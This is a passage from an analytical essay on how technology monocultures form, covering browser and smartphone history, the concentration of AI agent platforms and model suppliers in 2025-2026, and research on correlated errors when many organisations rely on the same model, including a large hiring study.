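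Liebowitz and Margolis, the critics of the QWERTY story, gave more credit to the product. In their 1999 book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft*, they argued that Microsoft gained share when reviewers began to rate its software as good as or better than its rivals'. The dates support them up to a point. PC makers received Internet Explorer with Windows 95 from the start, but five months later it still had only about 5% of browser use. Its share began to rise substantially with version 3 in August 1996, which reviewers considered nearly as good as Navigator. Bundling probably couldn't have won users for a bad browser, but once the two were about equal, hardly anyone had a reason to download Navigator.

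The government sued Microsoft in May 1998. By the time an appeals court ruled in June 2001 that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, Netscape was already a minor product.

Microsoft then let Internet Explorer stagnate, releasing version 6 in August 2001 and version 7 only in October 2006. Mozilla, a non-profit that grew out of Netscape, released Firefox in November 2004, and Google followed with Chrome in 2008. Both were free and took minutes to install, and people could try them without giving up Internet Explorer. In September 2010 StatCounter measured Internet Explorer at 49.87% of browsing worldwide, its first month below half.

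Businesses found it harder to leave Internet Explorer 6. Many had written internal software, for tasks such as expense claims and stock control, to suit that version's quirks. Some of it relied on ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages run Windows programs and that other browsers did not support. In South Korea, banks and shops used ActiveX for the security certificates that the government required for online payments, so customers needed Internet Explorer. The government ended the certificates' special status only in December 2020.

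Microsoft struggled to get rid of the old versions. In 2011 it set up a website urging people to abandon version 6, which was nearly ten years old. It retired Internet Explorer on most versions of Windows in June 2022, but kept an "IE mode" in its newer browser, Edge, for business software that still needs it. Microsoft promised to support this mode until at least 2029, which is 19 years after Internet Explorer lost its majority. In a March 2022 survey by Keyman's Net, a Japanese site for IT buyers, 49% of respondents said they used Internet Explorer at work, when its share of desktop browsing worldwide was around 1%. Readers of one Japanese trade site are hardly typical, but the gap suggests that worldwide share can miss a lot of business use.

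### Windows, Chromium and Android

Windows had an easy start because Microsoft already supplied MS-DOS to nearly every maker of IBM-compatible PCs, and customers could add Windows and keep their old programs. No competitor has since come close to displacing it on PCs, though its share of desktop web use fell from about 95% in 2009 to roughly 70% in 2025. Windows lost influence mostly because people started doing on phones what they used to do on PCs. In March 2017, StatCounter recorded slightly more web use on Android than on Windows (37.93% against 37.91%), but a company whose accounts ran on Windows was no freer to leave it than before.

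Google builds Chrome from Chromium, open-source software whose engine turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. Opera adopted Chromium in 2013, and Microsoft announced in December 2018 that it would rebuild Edge on it, partly because so many developers tested their websites mainly on Chrome. Someone who switches from Chrome to Edge therefore changes supplier but keeps the same engine, much as farmers got different hybrids with the same cytoplasm. iPhones are an exception because Apple long required every browser on them to use Apple's engine, and it has relaxed this rule only in some places.

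Chromium's rise was slow because Google had to persuade people to install Chrome on computers that came with another browser. Browser makers can leave Chromium more easily than they could leave Internet Explorer, because anyone may copy the code and develop it separately. Google started its own engine this way in 2013, from the one it had shared with Apple. But maintaining a separate engine is expensive, and few companies try.

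Android spread much faster. Google gave it to phone makers free, and dozens of them needed a system that could compete with the iPhone. The market was also growing quickly. Gartner counted 139 million smartphones sold in 2008 and 968 million in 2013, so most buyers were getting their first one. Symbian, the system on Nokia's phones, fell from 47% of sales in 2009 to almost none four years later.

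### Leaders that did not last

A list of technologies that came to dominate misleads readers about what happens to early leaders, because it leaves out those that failed, such as Netscape. Netscape's share of browser use reached four fifths about 13 months after it released Navigator, faster than anything in the table, but fell below half within another three years.

MySpace, a social network launched in 2003, followed a similar course. The measurement firm Hitwise estimated that it received about 80% of American visits to social networking sites in July 2006, while Facebook received less than 8%. Facebook overtook it in visitors worldwide in 2008 and in the United States in 2009, even though network effects should have protected MySpace. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011.

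BlackBerry never had so large a share, but its position in business looked strong. Companies ran special servers to connect BlackBerrys to their email, and their security departments trusted the phones. According to the measurement firm comScore, the share of American smartphone users with a BlackBerry fell from 43% in January 2010 to 6% three years later. Employees had bought iPhones and Android phones for themselves, then asked their employers to connect these to company email.

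Netscape and MySpace reached a four-fifths share sooner than any of the five technologies in the table and lost it within a few years, which is evidence against treating a steep rise as a sign of lock-in. Eight hand-picked cases can't show how often early leaders fail. The true rate is probably higher than three in eight, because people remember Netscape and MySpace for their former size but have forgotten most of the early leaders that faded before reaching half of their market.

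### What makes dominance come quickly

Market growth is the most obvious reason a newcomer can overtake a leader quickly. If a market triples in size and a newcomer wins three quarters of the new users, it ends up with half the market without taking any existing customers from competitors. Internet Explorer and Android both benefited from this. By one common estimate, there were about 16 million internet users at the end of 1995 and 360 million at the end of 2000, so at least nine in ten of the people online in 2000 had arrived after Netscape's peak. Market growth also explains how Facebook could pass MySpace so soon.

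Monocultures also form faster when a few companies choose for everyone else. Seed companies chose the cytoplasm, PC makers installed Windows, and phone makers adopted Android. Desktop users mostly chose Chrome one at a time, and it took far longer to spread. Speed also depends on how much effort adoption takes. Internet Explorer required no effort from new PC owners, while Android could spread only as people bought phones.

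Hosted agents, which run on a supplier's computers, share most of the features that helped earlier monocultures form quickly. Many companies are still choosing their first agent and can end up with whichever one is bundled with software they buy. The supplier doesn't need to wait for a harvest or for customers to replace their phones. The work of connecting and checking an agent slows adoption, whereas a browser was useful within a minute. Agents that draft emails could therefore spread about as fast as Internet Explorer did, while agents that pay invoices will probably take longer.

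Growth could just as easily help a challenger. As long as most eventual customers have yet to choose, a platform with 80% of today's agents could lose its lead to a newer rival, as MySpace did to Facebook.

The maize case is a weaker guide to how dependence on an AI agent might end. OpenAI reversed its faulty GPT-4o update in about a day, while the seed companies needed two years to replace their faulty seed. But if a supplier won't or can't fix a fault, the customer needs a fallback. The seed companies still had their maintainer lines and could hire teenagers to detassel the maize by hand. A business that has built its procedures around one agent and let its clerks go seems closer to the owners of software written for Internet Explorer 6, who had no ready fallback.

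BlackBerry is the best reason to doubt that comparison. Its business customers had servers, security policies and years of habit tied to it, yet most left within three years. They could leave partly because they used the phones to read email that they stored elsewhere. Customers of an agent platform could leave in much the same way if the agent kept its memory and instructions in a form that other platforms can read.

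## How concentrated agent platforms are in 2026 and how fast shares move

The agent market looks more concentrated when measured by model provider than by platform. Dozens of companies sell agent platforms, but most of their products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Many platforms, few models

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 95 candidates for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and kept 30. A product qualified only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own, change files or records as well as read them, and work for people with no engineering skills. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 Google searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The team left out agents that do only one kind of work, such as legal analysis. The Index therefore lists prominent general-purpose products, and a small supplier with an unusual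 model would probably not be on it.

Nearly all of the 30 rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, but five come from companies incorporated in China, where developers run their own models. If all five use Chinese models, at most 25 rely on the three American families.

Nine of the 30 let users choose among models from different companies, a feature found mostly in business products. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for their own workflows, selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI models. If an OpenAI model started making mistakes, a deployer on one of the nine could try another company's model the same day, although they might have to rewrite the agent's instructions. A Breeze customer would have to wait for HubSpot or change platforms.

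Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market split equally among ten suppliers scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines classify a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

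If the 30 products had equal sales and ten ran on each of the three American model families, the platform market would score 333 and the model market 3,333. Real sales are certainly less even, but the example shows how a market with many platforms can depend on a concentrated market for models.

### Two investors' estimates of spending

Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm with a large stake in Anthropic, estimates business spending on model APIs, the pay-per-use connections through which software calls a model. Its estimates combine a survey of roughly 500 American decision-makers with its own model of the market. For late 2025, it put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27%, Google's at 21% and Meta's at about 8%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,834, and the remaining 4% can add at most 16, so the concentration score is roughly 2,840, equivalent to 3.5 suppliers of equal size.

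According to the website State of AI, Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023. That share alone adds 2,500 to the index, so the market was already highly concentrated before another company overtook OpenAI.

A survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found a different leader. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report responses from 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. That share alone adds 3,136 to the index. If Anthropic and Google split the rest evenly, the index would be about 4,100, equivalent to 2.4 suppliers of equal size.

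Each investor's figures put the company it has backed first, which is a reason to distrust both sets. But the figures could also differ because the investors surveyed different people. Wang and colleagues left out coding start-ups, and Anthropic is strongest in coding. Their respondents came from an outside vendor's database and were not a random sample. Many large companies also adopted OpenAI's models early and kept them. Whichever company leads, both sets of shares show a highly concentrated market.

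Revenue gives some idea of which company was ahead later. Willison relays Financial Times figures in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that put annualised revenue for July 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and just over $40 billion for OpenAI. These totals include revenue from consumers, and they don't show which investor was right six months earlier.

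### A year of payments, and a forecast that failed

Ramp, which supplies company cards and bill-payment software to American businesses, counts a business as a supplier's customer in any month the business pays that supplier. On this measure, Anthropic's share of businesses rose from about 8% in April 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026, when it overtook OpenAI, which had 32.3%, as VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). By comparison, Internet Explorer took 22 months to go from about 5% to 36% of browser use.

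New products often spread along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens near a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds (the share who have adopted divided by the share who haven't) grow by the same factor every month. Anthropic's odds rose from 0.086 (7.9 ÷ 92.1) to 0.524 (34.4 ÷ 65.6) in a year, a factor of 6.1. At that pace, they would grow by a factor of about 2.47 (the square root of 6.1) in the next half year, reaching 1.30, or 56.5% of businesses, in October 2026. By April 2027, the share would reach 76%.

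Ramp changed its method in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which reports the May figures, to capture more spending by large companies, so this forecast needs to be tested with care. The changes since April reported there imply revised April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, which means that under the new method OpenAI led in April and Anthropic overtook it in May.

A fairer test uses the revised series throughout. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) gives Anthropic's revised figure for October 2025 as 16.6%. The second forecast in this table is a curve fitted to that figure and the 38.5% for April.

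| Month in 2026 | Forecast from the original series | Forecast from the revised series | Share that paid Anthropic (revised series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 38% | 43% | 41.0% |
| August | 49% | 57% | 43.5% |
| September | 53% | 62% | 43.8% |
| October | 56.5% | 66% | 44.8% |

Both forecasts were much too high by autumn. The first was 12 points too high for October, even though the change of method helped it by finding more Anthropic customers. The second, that 66% of businesses would pay Anthropic, was impossible because only 56.8% paid for any AI in October (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

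The mistake was to assume a ceiling of 100%. A logistic curve through the revised figures for October 2025, April 2026 and October 2026 has a ceiling of about 46%. That estimate is unreliable, because a curve with an adjustable ceiling can pass exactly through these three points whatever the real limit is. Anthropic also gained 1.1 points in October, after gaining almost nothing in August and September. But the example shows that a year of steep growth can be a poor guide to the next six months.

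Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, suggested in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that business adoption had reached the top of its S-curve, so further growth would have to come from existing customers using AI more. Newcomers can still grow quickly. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

### What the payment data miss

Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, but it counts a company with one subscription the same as a company with thousands of agents. By Kharazian's figures, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive through Ramp. In October the median business that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. Most of those heavy spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. A few hundred of them could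 change a supplier's share of spending without noticeably changing the share of businesses that pay it.

Ramp's series also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). This matters most for Google, which bundles Gemini into its Workspace office software, and for Microsoft. Ramp found that only 4.5% of businesses were paying Google for AI in the spring of 2026, but acknowledges in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that this is probably an undercount.

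Ramp and Menlo also differ widely on Google's share of spending. Ramp's dashboard (Ramp, 2026) puts it at 1.9% of spending on tokens, the units in which suppliers meter text, for the week ending 23 October, while Menlo put it at 21% of API spending. In Ramp's data, Anthropic had 60.5% of token spending and OpenAI 35.1%, which gives a concentration score of about 4,900, close to that of a market with two equal suppliers. Ramp's data cover only businesses that use its tool for tracking token costs, so Menlo's estimate is probably more representative of API customers as a whole.

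Payment data also can't be used to separate agents from other uses of AI. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) and Kharazian reasoned that agents working around the clock would spread token use more evenly over the week. But according to Freedom Bunker, Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that people still direct and supervise most business use of AI.

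This is good evidence against large numbers of agents running unattended, but weaker evidence against agents in general. An invoice agent has few invoices to process on a Sunday because few suppliers send them then, and a coding agent that an engineer starts on Monday morning may work alone for hours. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, so Ramp's figures are probably more informative about coding agents than about agents in accounts departments.

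Okta, which manages employees' logins, tracked AI products at more than 20,000 organisations from June 2022 to June 2026. In its data, Anthropic passed OpenAI in company accounts in March 2026 and in monthly users in April. Ramp's two methods, which use a different kind of data, put the change of leader in April and May, so the timing seems fairly reliable.

Okta also found that most organisations used more than one AI platform in June 2026. That finding deserves less weight because Okta's list includes office software such as Microsoft 365. An organisation that uses Microsoft 365 for email and ChatGPT for everything else would seem to count as using two. Okta also benefits if customers believe they need several platforms, because it sells login software that works across suppliers.

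### Open-weight models as a fallback

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's permission. If such models were nearly as good as closed ones, a company that lost access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could use an open-weight one instead.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is now fairly small. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks in early December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). A company that uses a model to read invoices could probably accept a three-month lag, but one defending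 its network against attackers with the newest models might not.

Few businesses have taken up the option. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimates that 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI in August used services offering many companies' models, including open-weight ones. That figure may include businesses that used only closed models, and it would miss any that run open-weight models on their own computers. These services don't seem to replace the leading suppliers, since 96.4% of the businesses that used them in June also used OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

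Low use of open models could mean that customers are satisfied with what they have, distrust Chinese models or find it hard to switch. Frank Nagle, who studies the economics of open-source software, told MIT Sloan that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, so an open one may cost more at first even if it eventually saves money. His estimate that open models could save $25 billion a year leaves out these switching costs. Open-weight models give customers a fallback for the model itself, but they don't make the rest of an agent platform easier to replace.

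### How a leader can be overtaken without losing customers

Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI without any net fall in OpenAI's share. On Ramp's revised series, 40.6% of businesses paid OpenAI in October 2026, the same as a year earlier, while Anthropic's share rose from 16.6% to 44.8%. The change of leader is therefore weaker evidence against lock-in than it looks, although Ramp's newsletter described the market in May as a "low-loyalty era".

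Most of Anthropic's growth must have come from businesses that already paid for AI, assuming the mix of businesses on Ramp stayed much the same. Anthropic gained about 28 points in a year, but the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only about 12. Even if every new buyer had chosen Anthropic, about 16 of the 28 points would have come from existing buyers.

Many of these customers now pay both companies. The two shares for October add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is half of the businesses that paid for AI. In January, the figure was 16% under Ramp's old method, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026).

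In the January data, about 4% of each company's business customers cancel every month. If all customers were equally likely to cancel, 39% would be gone after a year (1 − 0.96¹²). The loss is probably much smaller among serious users, since a business trying a few subscriptions can cancel more easily than one whose agents are connected to its accounts.

Ramp's newsletter also reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. This is hard to reconcile with the January finding that OpenAI's customers were not leaving for Anthropic. Either many businesses switched in the spring, or the 43% includes businesses that added Anthropic and kept their earlier supplier.

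Contracts don't seem to lock customers in much. Kharazian has heard from businesses that their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are not very restrictive and that customers usually have more bargaining power. This is hearsay, but it fits with Freedom Bunker's report that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, which suggests many customers could spend less without cancelling anything.

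A company that pays two suppliers may be free to switch between them or locked in to one. One company might send each new invoice to whichever model is better or cheaper that week. Another might use Anthropic's model only for a new coding project, and have OpenAI's built so deeply into its invoice agent that it can't replace it. Both would appear in Ramp's data as customers of two suppliers. Wang and colleagues found that many OpenAI customers still used older models because these "work well enough", and judged that switching costs were rising. Continued use of older models is only weak evidence of lock-in, though, because satisfied customers would keep using them too.

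Where work goes after prices change can help show how easily customers switch platforms. Between late September and late October, OpenAI's share of token spending on Ramp fell by 9 points, from 44.2% to 35.1%, while its share of tokens fell by only 3 points, from 40.2% to 37.2%. Much of the drop in its spending share came from lower average prices, which fell by 42% for OpenAI's tokens and 16% for Anthropic's. OpenAI's average price would also fall if customers chose more of its cheaper models. Its bigger price drop did not attract a larger share of the work. Customers might have been unable to move, preferred Anthropic's models, or needed longer than four weeks to switch.

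Because so many businesses were willing to try a second supplier, the changing lead is decent evidence that no model developer is assured of a customer's next project. It is poor evidence that companies can move an agent they already depend on, and even weaker evidence about platforms. At the very large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, Microsoft led in both workplace chat and coding applications, and 65% of respondents said they preferred established suppliers' products where these existed. Okta found that even after overtaking OpenAI, Anthropic had fewer than half as many company accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. Most of those Microsoft 365 users may use it only for email and documents, but Microsoft can offer all of them an agent and change the underlying model without losing the customer.

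## When many organisations get the same decisions from the same model

A company choosing a model for its agents usually wants the one that makes the fewest mistakes. If its competitors want the same thing, they may all choose the same model and make the same mistakes.

### A better tool that leaves its users worse off

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing a decision tool can hurt the firms that use it, even if it is more accurate than the tools it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own tool or with a more accurate shared one.

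Suppose two firms consider the same three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's own tool ranks the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and last 30% of the time, and the two tools err independently. The shared tool ranks her first 85% of the time and last 15%.

If each firm uses its own tool, they miss her only when both tools rank her wrongly, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so one of them hires her 91% of the time. If both use the shared tool, the second firm sees the same ranking as the first and can't catch a mistake in it, so she gets a job only 85% of the time.

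Each firm still has a reason to choose the shared tool. This table shows a firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over going first and going second.

| | Other firm uses its own tool | Other firm uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own tool | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the shared tool | 55.3% | 42.5% |

The shared tool is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 45.5%.

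The trap arises only if the shared tool is right between about 82% and 91% of the time. If it were more accurate, both firms would gain by sharing it, and if it were less accurate, a firm whose rival used it would do better to keep its own tool. The firms' own tools must also err fairly independently. If both misjudged the same person 15% of the time instead of 9%, the firms would do no better with them than with the shared tool.

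Raghavan now thinks that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, he and the philosopher Brian Hedden point out that separate decision-makers already share many errors. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents, for example, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Hedden and Raghavan also cite a later result that when firms choose freely among tools, the outcome is always at least half as good as the best possible one. In the worked case the loss is much smaller. The outstanding applicant gets a job 85% of the time when both firms use the shared tool, against 95.5% under the best arrangement, where one firm uses the shared tool and the other uses its own.

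A shared tool can also preserve the variety of separate tools by combining their results. Computer scientists call this an ensemble. In the worked case, a common list with each tool's first choice near the top would get her a job 91% of the time, the same as two separate tools. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 applicants and found that an ensemble picked slightly better applicants than separate tools did, while an ordinary shared tool came last. They concede that ensembles may be impractical, because the separate tools must be built first. An agent platform that sends every invoice to one model is an ordinary shared tool, so it gets none of this benefit.

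### Counting the people who fail everywhere

Applicants face a different risk, since one misjudgment by a widely used tool could lead every employer that uses it to reject the same person. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of this called outcome homogenisation. It is the share of people who get a bad outcome from every system, divided by the share who would if the systems' decisions were independent.

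Suppose three lenders each reject 20% of applicants. If they decide independently, 0.8% of applicants are rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use identical systems, 20% are, and the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected by chance is 25. A ratio of 1 means that people are rejected everywhere no more often than expected by chance.

The ratio is a poor guide to harm because its maximum depends on how often the systems reject people. Three identical systems that each reject half of all applicants have a ratio of only 4, while three that each reject 5% have a ratio of 400, although they harm far fewer people. Anyone comparing two markets also needs the underlying percentages.

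A high ratio also doesn't prove that the systems share a fault. Suppose the three lenders decide independently, except that they all follow a sensible rule of rejecting applicants with no income, who make up 10% of the total. Each lender also rejects one in nine of the others, so its overall rejection rate is still 20%. About 10.1% of applicants are now rejected by all three, and the ratio is nearly 13.

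In experiments on three standard datasets, the 2022 paper found that sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Retraining the whole model for each task produced less similar failures than adding a small trained layer on top. Two agents built on one model therefore won't necessarily fail the same people. But a harness leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it may be closer to the added layer, which produced more similar failures.

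### Four million job applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to real decisions. Their data came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers, and covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers could follow the same person across many employers that relied on one supplier, although the pymetrics system was neither an agent nor a language model.

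Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". About 42% of applications scored below 0.5. The researchers count these as rejections, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. They don't know whom the employers hired.

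Among people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were rejected by all four. That figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, and 42% if all four had used the same model. This rough calculation suggests that the models were far from identical, but it still gives a homogenisation ratio of about 3. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and found that more people than expected were rejected everywhere, for every number of applications.

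They also report that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed everywhere. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

Employers occasionally used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but few people had applied to two companies with the same one. More often, different models weighed the same game results in similar ways. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for later applications, so a bad session could hurt someone's applications for almost eleven months.

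To find out whether people rejected everywhere they applied could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers sampled 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their results through 495 models. Pymetrics managed this for 939 of them, and even the least successful got recommendations from 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers ran a second simulation in which each person applied only to positions that had attracted some of the same applicants as the person's real choices. In that simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

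The study also found racial disparities. US regulators may investigate an employer if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics's recommendations easily passed this test, with rates of 52.5% for Black applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 58.3% for white applicants. But the combined rates hid differences that cancelled out across positions. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants.

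The positions that failed the test received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, mistakenly gives these as percentages of people. In fact, 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in each of these positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

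Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers think they have probably undercounted the problem. Their finding doesn't establish that any employer broke the law. It also doesn't show that monoculture caused the disparities, because 156 employers with separate tools might have had disparities too. The employers' reliance on one supplier made the pattern easier to find, since pymetrics held comparable records for all of them. Hedden and Raghavan list easier detection of discrimination as a possible benefit of monoculture.

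### What the hiring data leave open

Like the calculation for the three lenders, the chance baseline treats applicants as interchangeable. Some people may have failed everywhere because they were poorly suited to every job they applied for, and the study did not measure suitability.

Bommasani and colleagues try to answer this with an earlier experiment, in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants failed at every company they applied to about as often as chance would predict. Among those who applied to four companies, for example, 29% heard from none of them, compared with an expected 33%. But Kline's team had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Because real applicants differ much more, the comparison can't show how often 156 employers with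 separate tools would have rejected the same real people.

The simulation suggests that the models were consistently much more likely to recommend some people than others. If 495 unrelated models had each recommended about 58% of applicants, nearly everyone would have received between 250 and 330 recommendations, but one person received only 52. That person may have been unsuited to most of the jobs, or bad at the games.

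Hedden and Raghavan object to the idea of exclusion itself. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job however the firms rank them. Even if every firm uses the same ranking, an applicant turned down by the first firm can be hired by the next, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available. And if the firms use separate rankings, an applicant whom every firm ranks second may still get no job if each firm has a different favourite.

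This is a sound objection to the claim that pymetrics put more people out of work. Its models had a fixed pass mark and no quota, so independent models would have given more people at least one recommendation. But a recommendation only brings an applicant to a recruiter's attention. If the employers filled the same number of posts either way, other applicants got the jobs that the rejected ones missed.

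The objection is weaker against the claim that the same people lose repeatedly. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as recent performance and new qualifications. But pymetrics's algorithm did not respond to such changes for up to 330 days, so an applicant could gain a qualification in that time and still get the same score.

The argument also depends on there being a fixed number of places, which isn't the case for many decisions that companies hand to agents. For example, a widely used model might mistake one small vendor's invoices for fraud. Agents at hundreds of companies could then withhold payment, and no other vendor would gain.

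### Whether a second supplier gives a second opinion

A company could try to protect itself by having another developer's model check the first one's work. But in a set of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If invoice agents behaved similarly, a company that asked a clerk to review invoices only when two models disagreed would miss about 60% of the cases in which both were wrong.

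Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others, which is also why two students who have never met tend to get the same exam questions wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues had used. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. In a set of 72 models, allowing for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

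The method has a weakness because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, it classifies the questions they miss as hard and does not count their agreement as excess. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenAI's models, which looked unrelated until the researchers added models from other companies to the analysis. In a larger and more varied set of 451 models, some excess agreement remained after adjusting for difficulty, and models with the same origins tended to cluster.

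The choice of baseline therefore strongly affects how much monoculture a researcher finds. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. The hiring study has the same problem, except that its baseline must account for applicants' suitability rather than the difficulty of questions.

A second model, though, is no help as a check if it misreads the same smudged total as the first, whether the cause is the smudge or the models' training. The cause matters when the company decides what else to try, because a clerk might also misread a smudge but would probably notice a mistake that only language models make.

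Models can also struggle to give different answers when a task requires it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a disease and nine other things. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The people could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told that they would receive a reward. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

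| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models changed their answers to suit the task, but two copies trying to differ still gave the same answer about seven times as often as two people did. Using different models cut the rate of matching answers from 27% to 9%, which is decent evidence that a second supplier can help, even if it doesn't make the answers fully independent.

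Individual models varied widely around these averages. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time. Models that reason step by step before answering did better than the others. All the models date from November 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The copies also received identical short instructions, whereas two companies' agents would have different memories and instructions.

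### When similar choices spread out again

Similar suggestions from models don't always lead to similar finished work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* analysed 61,565 programs from 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026, comparing their literal text and using a separate AI model to compare what they were trying to do. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, code style converged, most of all in details such as variable names and the commands for loading data, but there was no significant change in approach, including the choice of machine-learning methods. The pattern also held among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners can't explain it.

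In contests with more signs of AI-written code, contestants' approaches were somewhat more similar by one of the study's two measures, though the effect was about half as large as the effect on text. Programs in contests with more similar entries also lost more of their score when the organisers switched to hidden test data. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if many contestants had made the same mistake.

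The study suggests that contestants tell the AI which method to use and leave the details to it. They also have to stand out to win. Companies that hand their invoices to an agent leave far more to it and aren't rewarded for reading a tax line in an original way, so their methods could converge more than the contestants' did.

Shared information can also stop customers from discovering good options. Suppose a good haulage company's first few deliveries go badly through bad luck. If every customer's agent sees the same record, they may all stop using the company and never learn that it was unlucky. If customers had separate records, several of them would still try it. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this and consider it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They add that platforms can experiment deliberately, and that in some markets customers have to spread out anyway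 because they can't all have the same supplier.

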